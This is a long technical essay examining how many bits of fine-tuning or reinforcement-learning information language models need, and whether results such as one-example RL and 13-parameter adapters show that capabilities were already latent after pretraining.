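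The options that fine-tuning selects among can include things the model has never done. Suppose a model can perform 100 operations and can carry out any two of them in sequence. There are 10,000 ordered pairs, so selecting a pair takes 13.3 bits, only 6.6 more than selecting a single operation. Most of these pairs may never have appeared in training. If the model can combine operations this freely, a handful of examples could give it a new skill, using little more information than it would take to bring out an old one. Little information may therefore have sufficed because fine-tuning selected either an existing behaviour or a new combination of operations.

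### Can a yes-or-no label carry many bits?

Donoway and colleagues use selection to argue that a single binary label can provide far more than one bit, because it may rule out all but one of many hypotheses about the task. In the earlier example with eight rules, a "yes" ruled out seven and so provided 3 bits, but the average over both answers was only 0.54 bits.

That average is the mutual information between the label and the hypothesis. The reason it can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer lies in the formula

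mutual information = H(label) − H(label | hypothesis).

H(label) is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to encode it. H(label | hypothesis) is the average number of bits still needed given the correct hypothesis. It can't be negative, so the mutual information is never larger than H(label).

This limit still applies when there are more hypotheses. Lecture slides from the University of Liège describe a game in which a player looks for one submarine on a grid of 64 squares. A hit on the first shot would provide 6 bits, but the chance of a hit is only 1 in 64, and a miss provides about 0.02 bits. So the first shot provides 0.12 bits on average, less than the question about eight hypotheses.

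The formal version of the claim also relies on two assumptions that conflict unless there are as many labels as hypotheses. Donoway and colleagues assume that exactly one of m hypotheses agrees with the observed label, and that the hypotheses are evenly divided among the k possible labels, with m/k for each. Both can hold only if m/k = 1. For a yes-or-no label, this means two hypotheses and 1 bit of information. The result therefore doesn't cover the case it is meant to explain, in which a binary label eliminates many hypotheses.

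Their proof does limit the example's contribution to EDL to log₂ k bits, the number needed to specify one of the k labels. But they also say that the model's predictions can improve by log₂ m bits, which is too much for yes-or-no questions if m is greater than two. A learner whose hypotheses really are equally likely has an expected loss of at most 1 bit on any such question, so on average it can't improve by more than 1 bit per question.

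A longer label can carry more information. A worked solution of 200 tokens, averaging half a bit each, provides 100 bits. This helps explain how *Bits That Count* can report that a few bits in a single example are often enough for a model to reach much of its best performance.

Someone who already knows the correct hypothesis can also choose a question whose answer is "yes" only under that hypothesis. Encoding the label with the model then takes 3 bits every time. The additional information comes from the choice of question, which isn't counted in Alice's message.

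The case for earlier learning is stronger without the claim about binary labels. If one yes-or-no label could regularly supply 20 bits, success after a single label would not show that the model had received little information.

### The curves to expect when a model collects concepts

A single small total EDL may not be enough to tell elicitation from teaching. Donoway and colleagues also predict how EDL per example should change as the dataset grows. They model teaching with the coupon collector's problem, in which someone draws coupons at random until the set is complete. Each coupon represents a concept that the task requires.

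Suppose there are K concepts and each example involves one of them, chosen uniformly at random. The loss on a concept is high until the model has been trained on one example of it, then drops by Δ bits and stays there. The prediction follows in four steps.

1. After n examples, the expected share of concepts that the model hasn't met is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. For large K this is close to e^(−n/K).
2. Every concept costs an extra Δ bits the first time it appears. By then the model has met about K(1 − e^(−n/K)) concepts, so the message contains KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)) extra bits.
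3. The final model still has an extra loss of Δ on each concept it hasn't met. Its test loss is therefore higher by Δe^(−n/K) on average. EDL subtracts this amount n times.
4. Writing u for n/K, the result is

EDL = KΔ × [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)].

Dividing by n gives EDL per example:

EDL / n = Δ × [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)] / u.

When u is small, this is about Δu/2, so it rises with the number of examples. When u is large, it is about Δ/u, so it falls. It peaks at about 0.298Δ when u ≈ 1.79, the positive solution of e^u = 1 + u + u².

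With 100 concepts and a Δ of 1 bit, the figures are approximately as follows.

| Examples | Concepts seen | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 39% | 9 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 63% | 26 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 83% | 53 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 99% | 96 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 100 | 0.10 |

Early examples add little because a model that has learned ten concepts out of a hundred still does badly on most test questions, and late ones add little because they mostly repeat concepts from earlier examples. The total keeps rising towards KΔ, which is 100 bits here.

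The main text of the paper places the accelerating phase near K ln K examples, roughly the number needed to see every concept. For 100 concepts, the exact expected number is 519. But the formula puts the peak in EDL per example at 179 examples, when the model hasn't yet seen about 17 of the concepts, and growth in total EDL starts to slow even earlier, at 100 examples. An experimenter who expected the peak near full coverage would look for it in datasets almost three times too large.

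Donoway and colleagues predict that in elicitation, EDL per example only falls as the number of examples, n, grows. If one example is enough to show the model which behaviour to use, total EDL hardly changes after that, so EDL per example falls in proportion to 1/n. They say that EDL per example *may* rise in teaching, so a rise would be evidence against elicitation, but the lack of one would not rule out teaching.

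Their model implies that some teaching should look exactly like elicitation. Suppose a new task has only one concept, such as the meaning of an invented word. The first example takes an extra Δ bits and the model then knows the concept, so EDL is Δ for a dataset of any size. EDL per example is Δ/n, which falls as n grows. This case is an inference from the model, and Donoway and colleagues don't report it. The approximation used above isn't accurate for so few concepts, but the sums can easily be worked out exactly. With two concepts, EDL per example is the same after one example and after two, then falls. A rise requires at least three concepts.

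Skills a model already had can also look newly learned. The derivation still holds if the concepts are 100 skills that the model had from the start, each of which stays hidden until fine-tuning includes an example of it. The curve would rise and fall in the same way. In this derivation, the curve's shape depends on how many separate things the examples must cover, and only indirectly on whether fine-tuning teaches them or brings them out.

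An experiment can also miss the rise if its smallest dataset is too large. With ten concepts, the peak is near 18 examples, so an experiment that starts at 32 would find only a fall. Unequal concept frequencies blur the peak, because each concept peaks at a different dataset size, about 1.79 divided by the share of examples that involve it. That is 18 examples for a concept found in a tenth of the data and 1,790 for one found in a thousandth. Learning the answer format can also change the early part of the curve.

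Donoway and colleagues present their toy models as illustrations and warn that real learning mixes several effects. In particular, a network trained from scratch will rarely master a concept after one example. The model is useful mainly for showing that a rise and fall can happen without any change in how the network learns.

### The inference as a likelihood ratio

Since little information can suffice with or without a latent capability, the result is evidence whose strength depends on how often each happens. Bayes' rule gives

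odds after the result = odds before × P(little suffices | capability present) / P(little suffices | capability absent).

Suppose that 20 bits of fine-tuning information are enough for 90 per cent of models that already have a capability to perform a task, and for 9 per cent of comparable models that lack it. The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, which is 10. If a model had a 50 per cent chance of having the capability beforehand, finding that 20 bits are enough raises that chance to 91 per cent. If it had a 10 per cent chance, the result is 53 per cent. If the task is easier and 45 per cent of the models that lack the capability can learn it from 20 bits, the ratio drops to 2, and a 50 per cent chance rises only to 67 per cent.

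Premise 3, that a model without the capability would have needed much more information, means that the denominator of the fraction is small. The counting argument proves this for a randomly drawn answer key. For an invented word with a simple meaning, the denominator may be close to 1, in which case the result is very weak evidence. Most tasks of interest fall between these two cases, so no single ratio applies to all of them. To estimate the ratio for a given task, researchers need models known to have the capability and models known to lack it, all trained on that task with the same procedure.

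Finding that 20 bits aren't enough is evidence that the capability was absent. In the first example, 10 per cent of models with the capability and 91 per cent of those without it need more than 20 bits, so this finding multiplies the odds that the capability was present by 0.11. That ratio depends on Premise 3*, that a model with even a latent capability would have needed little information. If many latent capabilities took long training to bring out, the ratio would be closer to 1 and the finding would be weaker evidence of absence.

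A claim about pretraining requires comparing pretraining with mid-training. Fine-tuning may need just as few bits to bring out a skill learned in mid-training as one learned in pretraining. If so, the likelihood ratio between those two histories is about 1, and the result barely changes their odds. The result may also fail to distinguish a model that had the whole skill from one that had only its parts. If combining the parts takes 7 extra bits and the experiment counts anything under 1,000 bits as little, both kinds of model will usually fall below that threshold.

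## How little information do real models need?

Published estimates of how much information real language models need range from a few bits to several gigabytes. The models differ in what they can do, but much of the spread comes from what researchers count as information and how high a score they require.

### Training a few parameters

One way to limit information is to let fine-tuning change very few numbers. In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta tuned RoBERTa, an early pretrained language model, by adjusting 200 numbers, which a fixed random projection converted into changes to all the model's weights. The tuned model reached 90 per cent of the score from full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. The smallest number of adjustable values that reaches such a target is called the task's intrinsic dimension.

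Ninety per cent of the score sounds better than it is, because a model that guesses also gets some answers right. Performance gap recovered removes this advantage:

gap recovered = (limited score − untuned score) / (fully fine-tuned score − untuned score).

If a model scores 40 before fine-tuning, 60 after limited fine-tuning and 80 after full fine-tuning, the limited fine-tuning produces half the improvement that full fine-tuning does, even though 60 is three quarters of 80.

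*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 individual parameters, chosen at random, recovered up to 50 per cent of the performance gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering.

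At 16 bits each, 10 to 100 parameters hold 160 to 1,600 bits, or 20 to 200 bytes. A random seed of a few bytes can specify which parameters they are. Recovering 95 per cent takes 1,000 to 10,000 parameters, or 2 to 20 kilobytes. The counting argument is stronger here than with a low excess description length (EDL), because a hundred 16-bit parameters have at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ combinations of values. Fine-tuning them can therefore produce at most that many models, however much data it uses.

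It may still take thousands of examples to find good values for those hundred parameters. The study therefore measures how small a change fine-tuning has to make to the model, and that change could be small even if finding it takes a lot of data.

The relationship between the number of trained parameters and the gap recovered fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at both ends. Suppose the number of parameters is on a logarithmic scale, and the model recovers half the gap at 100 parameters and 95 per cent at 10,000. It would then recover about 19 per cent at 10 parameters and 81 per cent at 1,000. The curve doesn't show a point where the model stops using an old skill and starts learning a new one.

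The study suggests that parameter counts could help distinguish elicitation from teaching, but doing so would require measuring the same curve in models known to lack the capability.

### Turning data, adapters and prompts into programs

It isn't obvious whether a 100-parameter adapter contains more information than a prompt with three worked examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare such methods by writing each as a complete program with access to the model's weights and measuring the program's length.

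- A data program stores training examples. The model compresses each batch before training on it, so text that it predicts well takes up little room. When the program runs, it decompresses a batch, trains on it and goes on to the next. This is Alice's protocol, except that the message includes the inputs as well as the labels.
- An adapter program stores the trained adapter, normally at 16 bits per parameter. One variant, Bayesian-LoRA, also learns how many parameters to keep and how precisely to store them.
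- A prompt program stores a compressed prompt with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.

The length also includes the Python script that does the training, so it covers the choice of examples and learning rate, which Alice's message leaves out.

The experiments used three open models, SmolLM3-3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. The main experiments started from the last checkpoint of each model's first training stage, before any mid-training. The three tasks were GSM8K's maths word problems, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules that a script can check, such as writing only in lower case. The training sets contained 395,000 maths problems, 100,000 translations and 37,000 instruction examples. The data programs used between 8 and 32,768 of these examples, or the full set.

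| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits (150 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | about 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

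Before adaptation, Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. On GSM8K, the three untuned models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent.

A script that runs the model with an empty prompt already takes 2,952 bits, so the 4,358-bit program used only 1,406 more bits, or 176 bytes, to bring the 32B model to 72.2 per cent. The model started somewhere between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent, so the program closed between 87 and 92 per cent of the gap to 78.4 per cent.

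It seems very unlikely that 545 bytes of code could solve most grade-school word problems without a language model, so the result is strong evidence that the checkpoint already contained most of what the task requires. It is also good evidence that the model acquired this in pretraining, because the checkpoint came from before mid-training. But 1,406 bits could easily encode a way to combine skills that the model had only separately. In the earlier example of a model with 100 operations, selecting an ordered pair of them took only 13.3 bits.

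The capability may not have been latent, since an ordinary test might have revealed it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that the shortest programs were mostly prompts, and researchers commonly test pretrained models with prompts that contain a few worked examples. If the 4,358-bit program is a prompt of this kind, the starting score may be low mostly because an empty prompt is a poor test.

### When the measured length is too long

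The largest figure in the table, 50 billion bits for SmolLM3-3B, is more suspect. Storing 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 48 billion bits, so this "program" probably replaces all of the model's weights.

Those weights came from training the original model on the maths dataset, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues put at about 30 million bits. That must be the compressed size, because it is only about 76 bits for each of the 395,000 problems. A program that stored this dataset and repeated the training run exactly would produce the same weights, but would be over 1,600 times shorter than a program that stored the weights themselves.

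Their search may have missed that program because it tried learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ for programs that store data, but 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for programs that store the whole model. They conclude that pretrained models can require gigabytes to reach their best performance. On this task, the gigabytes more likely reflect an inefficient way of storing the result than the amount of information fine-tuning supplied.

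Compressing the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model has the same problem. BitDelta, a 2024 method that Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, reduces this difference to about 1 bit per parameter. For SmolLM3-3B, this would still be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the dataset.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried combining the data and parameter methods. They stored a small set of examples along with numbers that controlled how strongly each training update affected each layer. This didn't produce better programs. They say it is unclear whether the earlier programs were already close to the shortest possible or whether this was a poor way to combine the methods.

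### Random, pretrained and post-trained checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints gives more direct evidence about a model's history. In the first comparison of Olmo3-7B's checkpoints, pretraining raised the best GSM8K score from 1.1 to 67.6 per cent.

On IFEval, the best score rose from 26.6 to 68.5 per cent. The random model could reach the lower score without knowing any language because some of the rules, such as avoiding commas, are easy to satisfy with nonsense. An IFEval score in the twenties is therefore no evidence of earlier learning, even if a very short program produces it.

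Post-training raised the best scores further. For SmolLM3-3B, the GSM8K score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent and the IFEval score from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent. Post-training had a larger effect on the program length needed to reach the best scores. The post-trained checkpoints' scores levelled off with programs of 10,000 bits, while the pretrained checkpoints were still far below their best scores with programs of 100,000 bits.

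Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes what the model learned in pretraining easier to access. But the post-training of both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training data for IFEval and GSM8K, so a post-trained model might need only a short program because it had already been trained on the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and repeat the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They plot the resulting curves but do not discuss how far the curves rule it out.

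Mid-training is a second complication. The pretrained checkpoint comes from the end of the first stage and the post-trained one from the end of the whole process, so the difference between them includes mid-training as well as post-training. SmolLM3 had 3.2 trillion tokens of mid-training followed by post-training on 37.5 billion unique tokens, and Olmo3-7B had 150 billion tokens of mid-training and 45 billion of post-training. The shorter programs could be largely due to mid-training. Repeating the comparison with a checkpoint from the end of mid-training would help to settle this, and someone could do it because both projects are open.

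### A few bits from a single example

*Bits That Count* reports much smaller amounts of information, partly because it measures EDL, which leaves out the training inputs and the script that a program has to contain.

The study covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. According to the abstract, elicitation explains the successes from a single example, and teaching takes orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance.

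Donoway and colleagues preview the same results in their January 2026 paper. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, named after a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories. As the amount of data increased, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. Their theory predicts this pattern, which is unlikely to be a quirk of one model because it appeared in several model families.

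How strongly the comparison supports the inference depends on how the experimenters decided which tasks were elicited and which were taught. If they had classified tasks by how much information each required, the elicited tasks would have required less by definition. The comparison needs separate evidence of what each model knew beforehand, which the experimenters tried to provide with their deliberate pre-teaching experiments.

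Here too, if the single example was the best of many, choosing it supplied information that EDL doesn't count.

#### Bits per trainable parameter

LoRA begins to do worse than full fine-tuning when EDL per trainable adapter parameter passes a threshold. Donoway and colleagues put this threshold at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching.

For an adapter with 65,536 parameters, these figures mean the following:

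- In elicitation, the adapter starts to fall behind somewhere between about 655 and 6,554 bits of EDL.
- In teaching, it keeps up until EDL exceeds about 65,536 bits.

The adapter is the same size in teaching and in elicitation. If it can absorb 65,536 bits in teaching, lack of storage can't be why it falls behind at 655 bits in elicitation. This counts against Donoway and colleagues' explanation, which attributes the difference to how much new structure each kind of learning has to store.

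The threshold is EDL divided by the smallest number of parameters that is enough for the task. It can be low because the task needs few bits or because it needs many parameters. If elicitation takes 100 bits of EDL but an adapter needs between 1,000 and 10,000 parameters to influence the model in the right way, the threshold is between 0.1 and 0.01 bits per parameter, even though the adapter has plenty of unused storage. The random-parameter study fits this explanation, since recovering 95 per cent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. But the comparison is only rough, because the study used individually chosen parameters rather than LoRA.

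Donoway and colleagues describe the thresholds as empirical observations that still lack a theoretical explanation. Until someone explains them, they are more useful for choosing an adapter's size than for deciding whether a model already had a capability. Even to choose a size, a developer has to know which of the two thresholds applies, because they differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Does a small amount of fine-tuning get all the way?

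So far, "high score" has meant anything from half the available improvement to nearly all of it. Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis focus on the improvement that remains. Raghavendra and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, and Nathan Lambert, in a 2025 book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, take the hypothesis to imply that a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance. They find that scores on many tasks keep rising with much more fine-tuning or post-training, and conclude that the hypothesis is at best incomplete.

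Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that nobody can say how much information a task needs without stating a target score. Olmo3-32B, for example, reached 72.2 per cent on GSM8K with 4,358 bits, but the program that reached 78.4 per cent was about 275 times longer. Even their longest programs didn't substantially improve on that score, and the researchers suggest that saturating the task may take considerably more information still. Both sides can therefore be right, because the model needs little information to reach 70 per cent and a great deal to reach 80.

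This resolves the confusion, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Their version claims that a relatively small program can reach a relatively high score on many complex tasks, and they deliberately don't set a number for either. If the limits were one kilobyte and 70 per cent on GSM8K, the 32B model would pass and Olmo3-7B would fail, because its best score was 67.6. If they were one megabyte and 65 per cent, Olmo3-7B would pass too, but SmolLM3-3B would still fail. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to choose the limits before seeing the results.

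Stating the target also doesn't show what the extra information does. The bits that raise a model's score from 72 to 78 per cent might correct rare mistakes in a skill it already has, or add facts and methods it never learned, and the curve of score against program length looks the same either way.

#### Moving the finishing line

Experiments without correct labels show how much the target matters. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes a method in which a model labels examples itself, using its predictions from one round as worked examples in the next round's prompt. The method also makes the predictions logically consistent with one another. Fine-tuning repeatedly in this way closed 91 to 99 per cent of the performance gap between the untuned model and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

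Alice doesn't need to send any labels, because Bob can generate them himself. This is strong evidence that the model could already do most of what the correctly labelled data trained it to do. The inputs and the consistency rules still supply some information, but they don't include the correct labels.

The result held for about 2,000 training examples but not for about 30,000. With the larger dataset, fine-tuning on correct labels improved the model more than the unsupervised method did. Suppose a model scores 40 before tuning, 78 with the unsupervised method and 80 after fine-tuning on 2,000 correct labels. The unsupervised method then achieves 95 per cent of the gain from correct labels. If fine-tuning on 30,000 correct labels raises the score to 88 and the unsupervised score stays at 78, that share drops to 79 per cent.

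The same caution applies to the random-parameter results. Recovering 95 per cent of the gap means less if the full fine-tuning used a small dataset or stopped early. It also means less if the task has little room for improvement, because the last few per cent may then be where new learning would show up.

#### A different meaning of "superficial"

A third criticism concerns which parts of the model are trained. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, count knowledge as superficial if training only the final layer, a linear map from the model's internal representation to its predictions, is enough to bring it out. This was not enough for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, so they concluded that fine-tuning on those tasks does more than bring out superficial knowledge.

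Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the same kind of training and found that it produced neither short programs nor high scores. A single layer can be very large. For example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an internal representation of 4,096 numbers, the final layer has about 410 million parameters, or 6.6 billion bits at 16 bits each. Training only that layer restricts where the model changes, but the change can still be billions of bits in size. A 200-byte change elsewhere in the model could succeed even if rewriting the whole final layer fails.

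Chen and colleagues did show that the solution wasn't available as a simple linear readout. Their finding is evidence about the form in which the model held its knowledge, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge was absent. Later layers can only use what earlier layers pass on, so fine-tuning may need to change the earlier layers before a skill can affect the output.

### Capabilities by degrees

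If the amount of information depends so heavily on the target score, whether a checkpoint "has" a capability may be too crude a question. On some tasks, models perform at about chance until they reach a certain overall quality, and then begin to improve. Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that fine-tuning makes this improvement begin in weaker models, and that with more fine-tuning data it begins in weaker models still.

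A checkpoint just below the point where a skill usually appears may therefore need only a little fine-tuning data to show it, while a weaker checkpoint needs more. On this view, capabilities develop gradually during pretraining, and the amount of fine-tuning data a model needs indicates how far a capability has developed. This agrees with Li and Liu's practical test, in which a model has a capability only relative to a budget.

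The Olmo3 results are consistent with this, since 545 bytes took the 32B model past the best score that the 7B model reached with about 625 kilobytes. But fine-tuning data can also make up for pretraining that a weaker model lacked. A checkpoint that needs 10,000 examples may have the whole skill in a form that is hard to reach, or it may have half the skill and learn the rest from the examples, and the onset would move in both cases.

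## Does reinforcement learning from very little data support the inference?

Reinforcement learning has produced large improvements from little data. One group doubled a model's score on a maths test by training it on a single problem, and another came close to the performance of full fine-tuning by training only 13 parameters. Both used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own solutions and a checker marks them. This differs from the supervised fine-tuning discussed so far, so the results may support the inference less strongly than they appear to. One round of the training goes as follows.

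1. The model samples several solutions to a problem, typically between 4 and 32.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs tests on the code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Training raises the probability of the solutions that scored above the average for that problem and lowers the probability of the others.
4. The updated model samples new solutions.

If three of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.375. In a simple version of the method, each correct solution gets a weight of 0.625 and each wrong one a weight of −0.375. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

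### At most one bit per attempt

Like any yes-or-no label, a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit on average. It provides a full bit if the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts and 0.01 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand. Attempts can be tens of thousands of tokens long, so each one can take a lot of computation. The blog post *bits per sample* gives the information gained per unit of computation as the number of samples per unit times the bits per sample. Both factors are usually low in reinforcement learning.

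Thinking Machines gives a short proof of the limit. The update from one attempt is the direction that would make the sampled text more likely, multiplied by the reward relative to the average. The model sampled the text without seeing the answer, so only this multiplier can provide new information about what the checker rewards. The update therefore can't contain more of this information than the entropy of the multiplier. The proof covers the policy-gradient methods described above, but other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more information from each attempt.

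A limit of one bit per attempt keeps the total information small only if there are few attempts. In one of its experiments, Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard LoRA adapter for the model, with about 3 million parameters, performed as well as full fine-tuning. But 320,000 bits is a lot compared with the 4,358-bit program in the previous section that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, so its limit was 5.3 million bits, about the length of the program that Olmo3-7B needed for its best GSM8K score.

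If the model writes a 1,000-token attempt at half a bit per token, the attempt contains 500 bits, but they come from the random number generator. If Alice and Bob use the same seed, Bob can generate the same attempts himself, and Alice only has to send the rewards. If Bob also has the answers and the checker, he can compute the rewards too, and Alice doesn't have to send anything more.

But training on text that didn't come from a teacher can still produce new skills. Programs have learned to play Go better than any human by starting from random parameters and playing against themselves. The only outside information they had about the game was its rules, which fit on a page. The programs lacked the skill at the start, so Premise 3, that a model without the capability would have needed much more information, is false in this case. A great deal of computation made up for the lack of data. *How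 Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls reinforcement learning's success with language models puzzling, given how few bits it supplies. One possible explanation is that the models already had the skills, and another is that they learned them through heavy computation, as the Go programs did.

### One training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score. The model's average score over six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent with one problem and to 35.9 per cent with all 1,209.

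The computation was not small. Each step used 1,024 attempts at the problem, and the runs lasted for up to about 2,000 steps, or two million attempts. Counting rewards would give a limit of two million bits, but all of those rewards follow from one answer. One of the two most effective problems asks for the speed of the wind on a sail, and its answer in the dataset is 12.8. The untrained model already gave that answer in 6.3 per cent of 128 attempts, so the answer takes about 4 bits to encode. (Another 57.8 per cent gave 12.7, which is more accurate.)

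Choosing one problem out of 1,209 can add up to 10 bits of information, but the choice mattered little. Of the 14 problems that Wang and colleagues list as tested alone, 12 raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The other two had a wrong answer or were too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward. The design of a problem can also supply information. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single maths problem improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a constructed problem worked better than any natural one.

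Wang and colleagues also ran several controls on the same model.

| Training or prompt | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| One problem, reward for the listed answer | 72.8% |
| 1,209 problems, 90 per cent with wrong answers | 67.8% |
| One problem, reward for any answer the checker could read | 65.4% |
| One problem, with 929725 as its "correct" answer | 64.4% |
| No reward, only pressure towards more varied output | 63.4% |
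| No training, one solved problem in the prompt | 59.0% |

(The rule for picking the best checkpoint varied between experiments, so small differences in the table mean little.)

Rewarding the model for any readable answer, correct or not, produced 80 per cent of the improvement on MATH500 and two thirds of the improvement on the six-benchmark average. Before training, the model put its final answer in the required box only about 60 per cent of the time, and up to about 40 per cent of its responses ended in repetition. The low starting score was therefore partly due to unfinished answers. When a second model marked the responses by looking for the correct answer anywhere in them, not just in the box, the score was almost the same, at 35.8 per cent, so the low score wasn't simply a marking error.

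The reward for the listed answer added another 7.4 points. Some of this gain came after the model had mastered its only training problem. Its accuracy on that problem approached 100 per cent within 100 steps, but when the model was trained on the other of the two best problems, the six-benchmark average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. A reward that the model receives 99.5 per cent of the time provides only 0.05 bits of information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pressure towards varied output keeps changing how the model reasons, while training on the one problem penalises changes that lead to wrong answers. If so, the model was improving through practice while the data provided almost no new information.

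The results from another model family are much weaker. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent after training on one problem, and to 43.2 per cent after training on 1,209. Ten steps of training that encouraged varied output, with no reward, raised it to 47.8 per cent. For this model, there is no sign that the problem or its answer caused the gain.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already in the base model, since one example adds almost no knowledge. This is convincing for Qwen, especially given the controls that provided no information about correct answers. But Qwen's developers gave it extensive extra training on mathematics before releasing it as a base model. The skill could have come from that stage, which would count as mid-training here, rather than from the original pretraining.

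### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) limited the number of trained parameters instead of the number of problems. Its adapter, TinyLoRA, uses fixed random combinations of the main directions in which each of the model's weight matrices already acts. Training adjusts only the strength of each combination. Many layers can share these strengths, so the whole adapter can have as few as one parameter.

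Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91 per cent on GSM8K with an adapter of only 13 trained parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem every time, so the rewards could have provided up to 90,000 bits. But the adapter's 208 bits can specify at most 2²⁰⁸ different models, so the counting argument applies here as it did to the randomly chosen parameters.

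How much the 13 parameters improved the model is less clear. Morris and colleagues give its starting score as 76 per cent in the text, which makes the gain 15 points. Their main table, from a second experiment with harder training problems, shows the same model scoring 88.2 per cent before training and 91.8 per cent with 13 parameters, a gain of only 3.6 points. The table lists 76.0 per cent as the starting score of the smaller 3B model. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Over six benchmarks, including GSM8K, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent after full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore recovered about 66 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 recovered about 87 per cent. These figures are approximate because the untuned and fully fine-tuned scores come from another group's evaluation.

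Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with such small adapters. On GSM8K it reached 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91 and 95 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning has to fit every detail of the solutions, including irrelevant ones, whereas rewards indicate which features matter. But supervised fine-tuning also used solutions from another source, while reinforcement learning used the model's own, which it was already likely to produce. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the result might change if supervised fine-tuning used the model's own outputs. Without that comparison, it isn't clear whether the small adapter succeeded because of the rewards or because the model trained on its own solutions.

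Their tentative explanation is that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Two other results fit this. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models. If the 13 parameters contained the method for solving word problems, the choice of starting model should matter less.

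However, the study provides little evidence about pretraining because its models were already instruction-tuned. As with Olmo3's post-trained checkpoint, 26 bytes might be enough because earlier post-training had already covered this kind of problem.

### Rewards unrelated to the answers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even with incorrect rewards or with random ones, which provide no information about mathematics. The effect appeared only in some model families.

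Random rewards can have a consistent effect because the usual algorithms clip their updates, which means they limit how far one step can change a probability. Without clipping, random rewards should on average push the model equally in every direction, because correct and incorrect solutions are equally likely to get a 1. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's output, or how varied it is. The problems it used for training probably weren't in Qwen2.5-Math's training data, so the change in entropy doesn't seem to depend on earlier training on them.

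If a model improves when trained with random rewards, the improvement must come from the starting checkpoint together with the training procedure, not from the correct answers. This is about the strongest evidence possible for the first claim, that the capability was in the checkpoint, but it doesn't show which capability that was.

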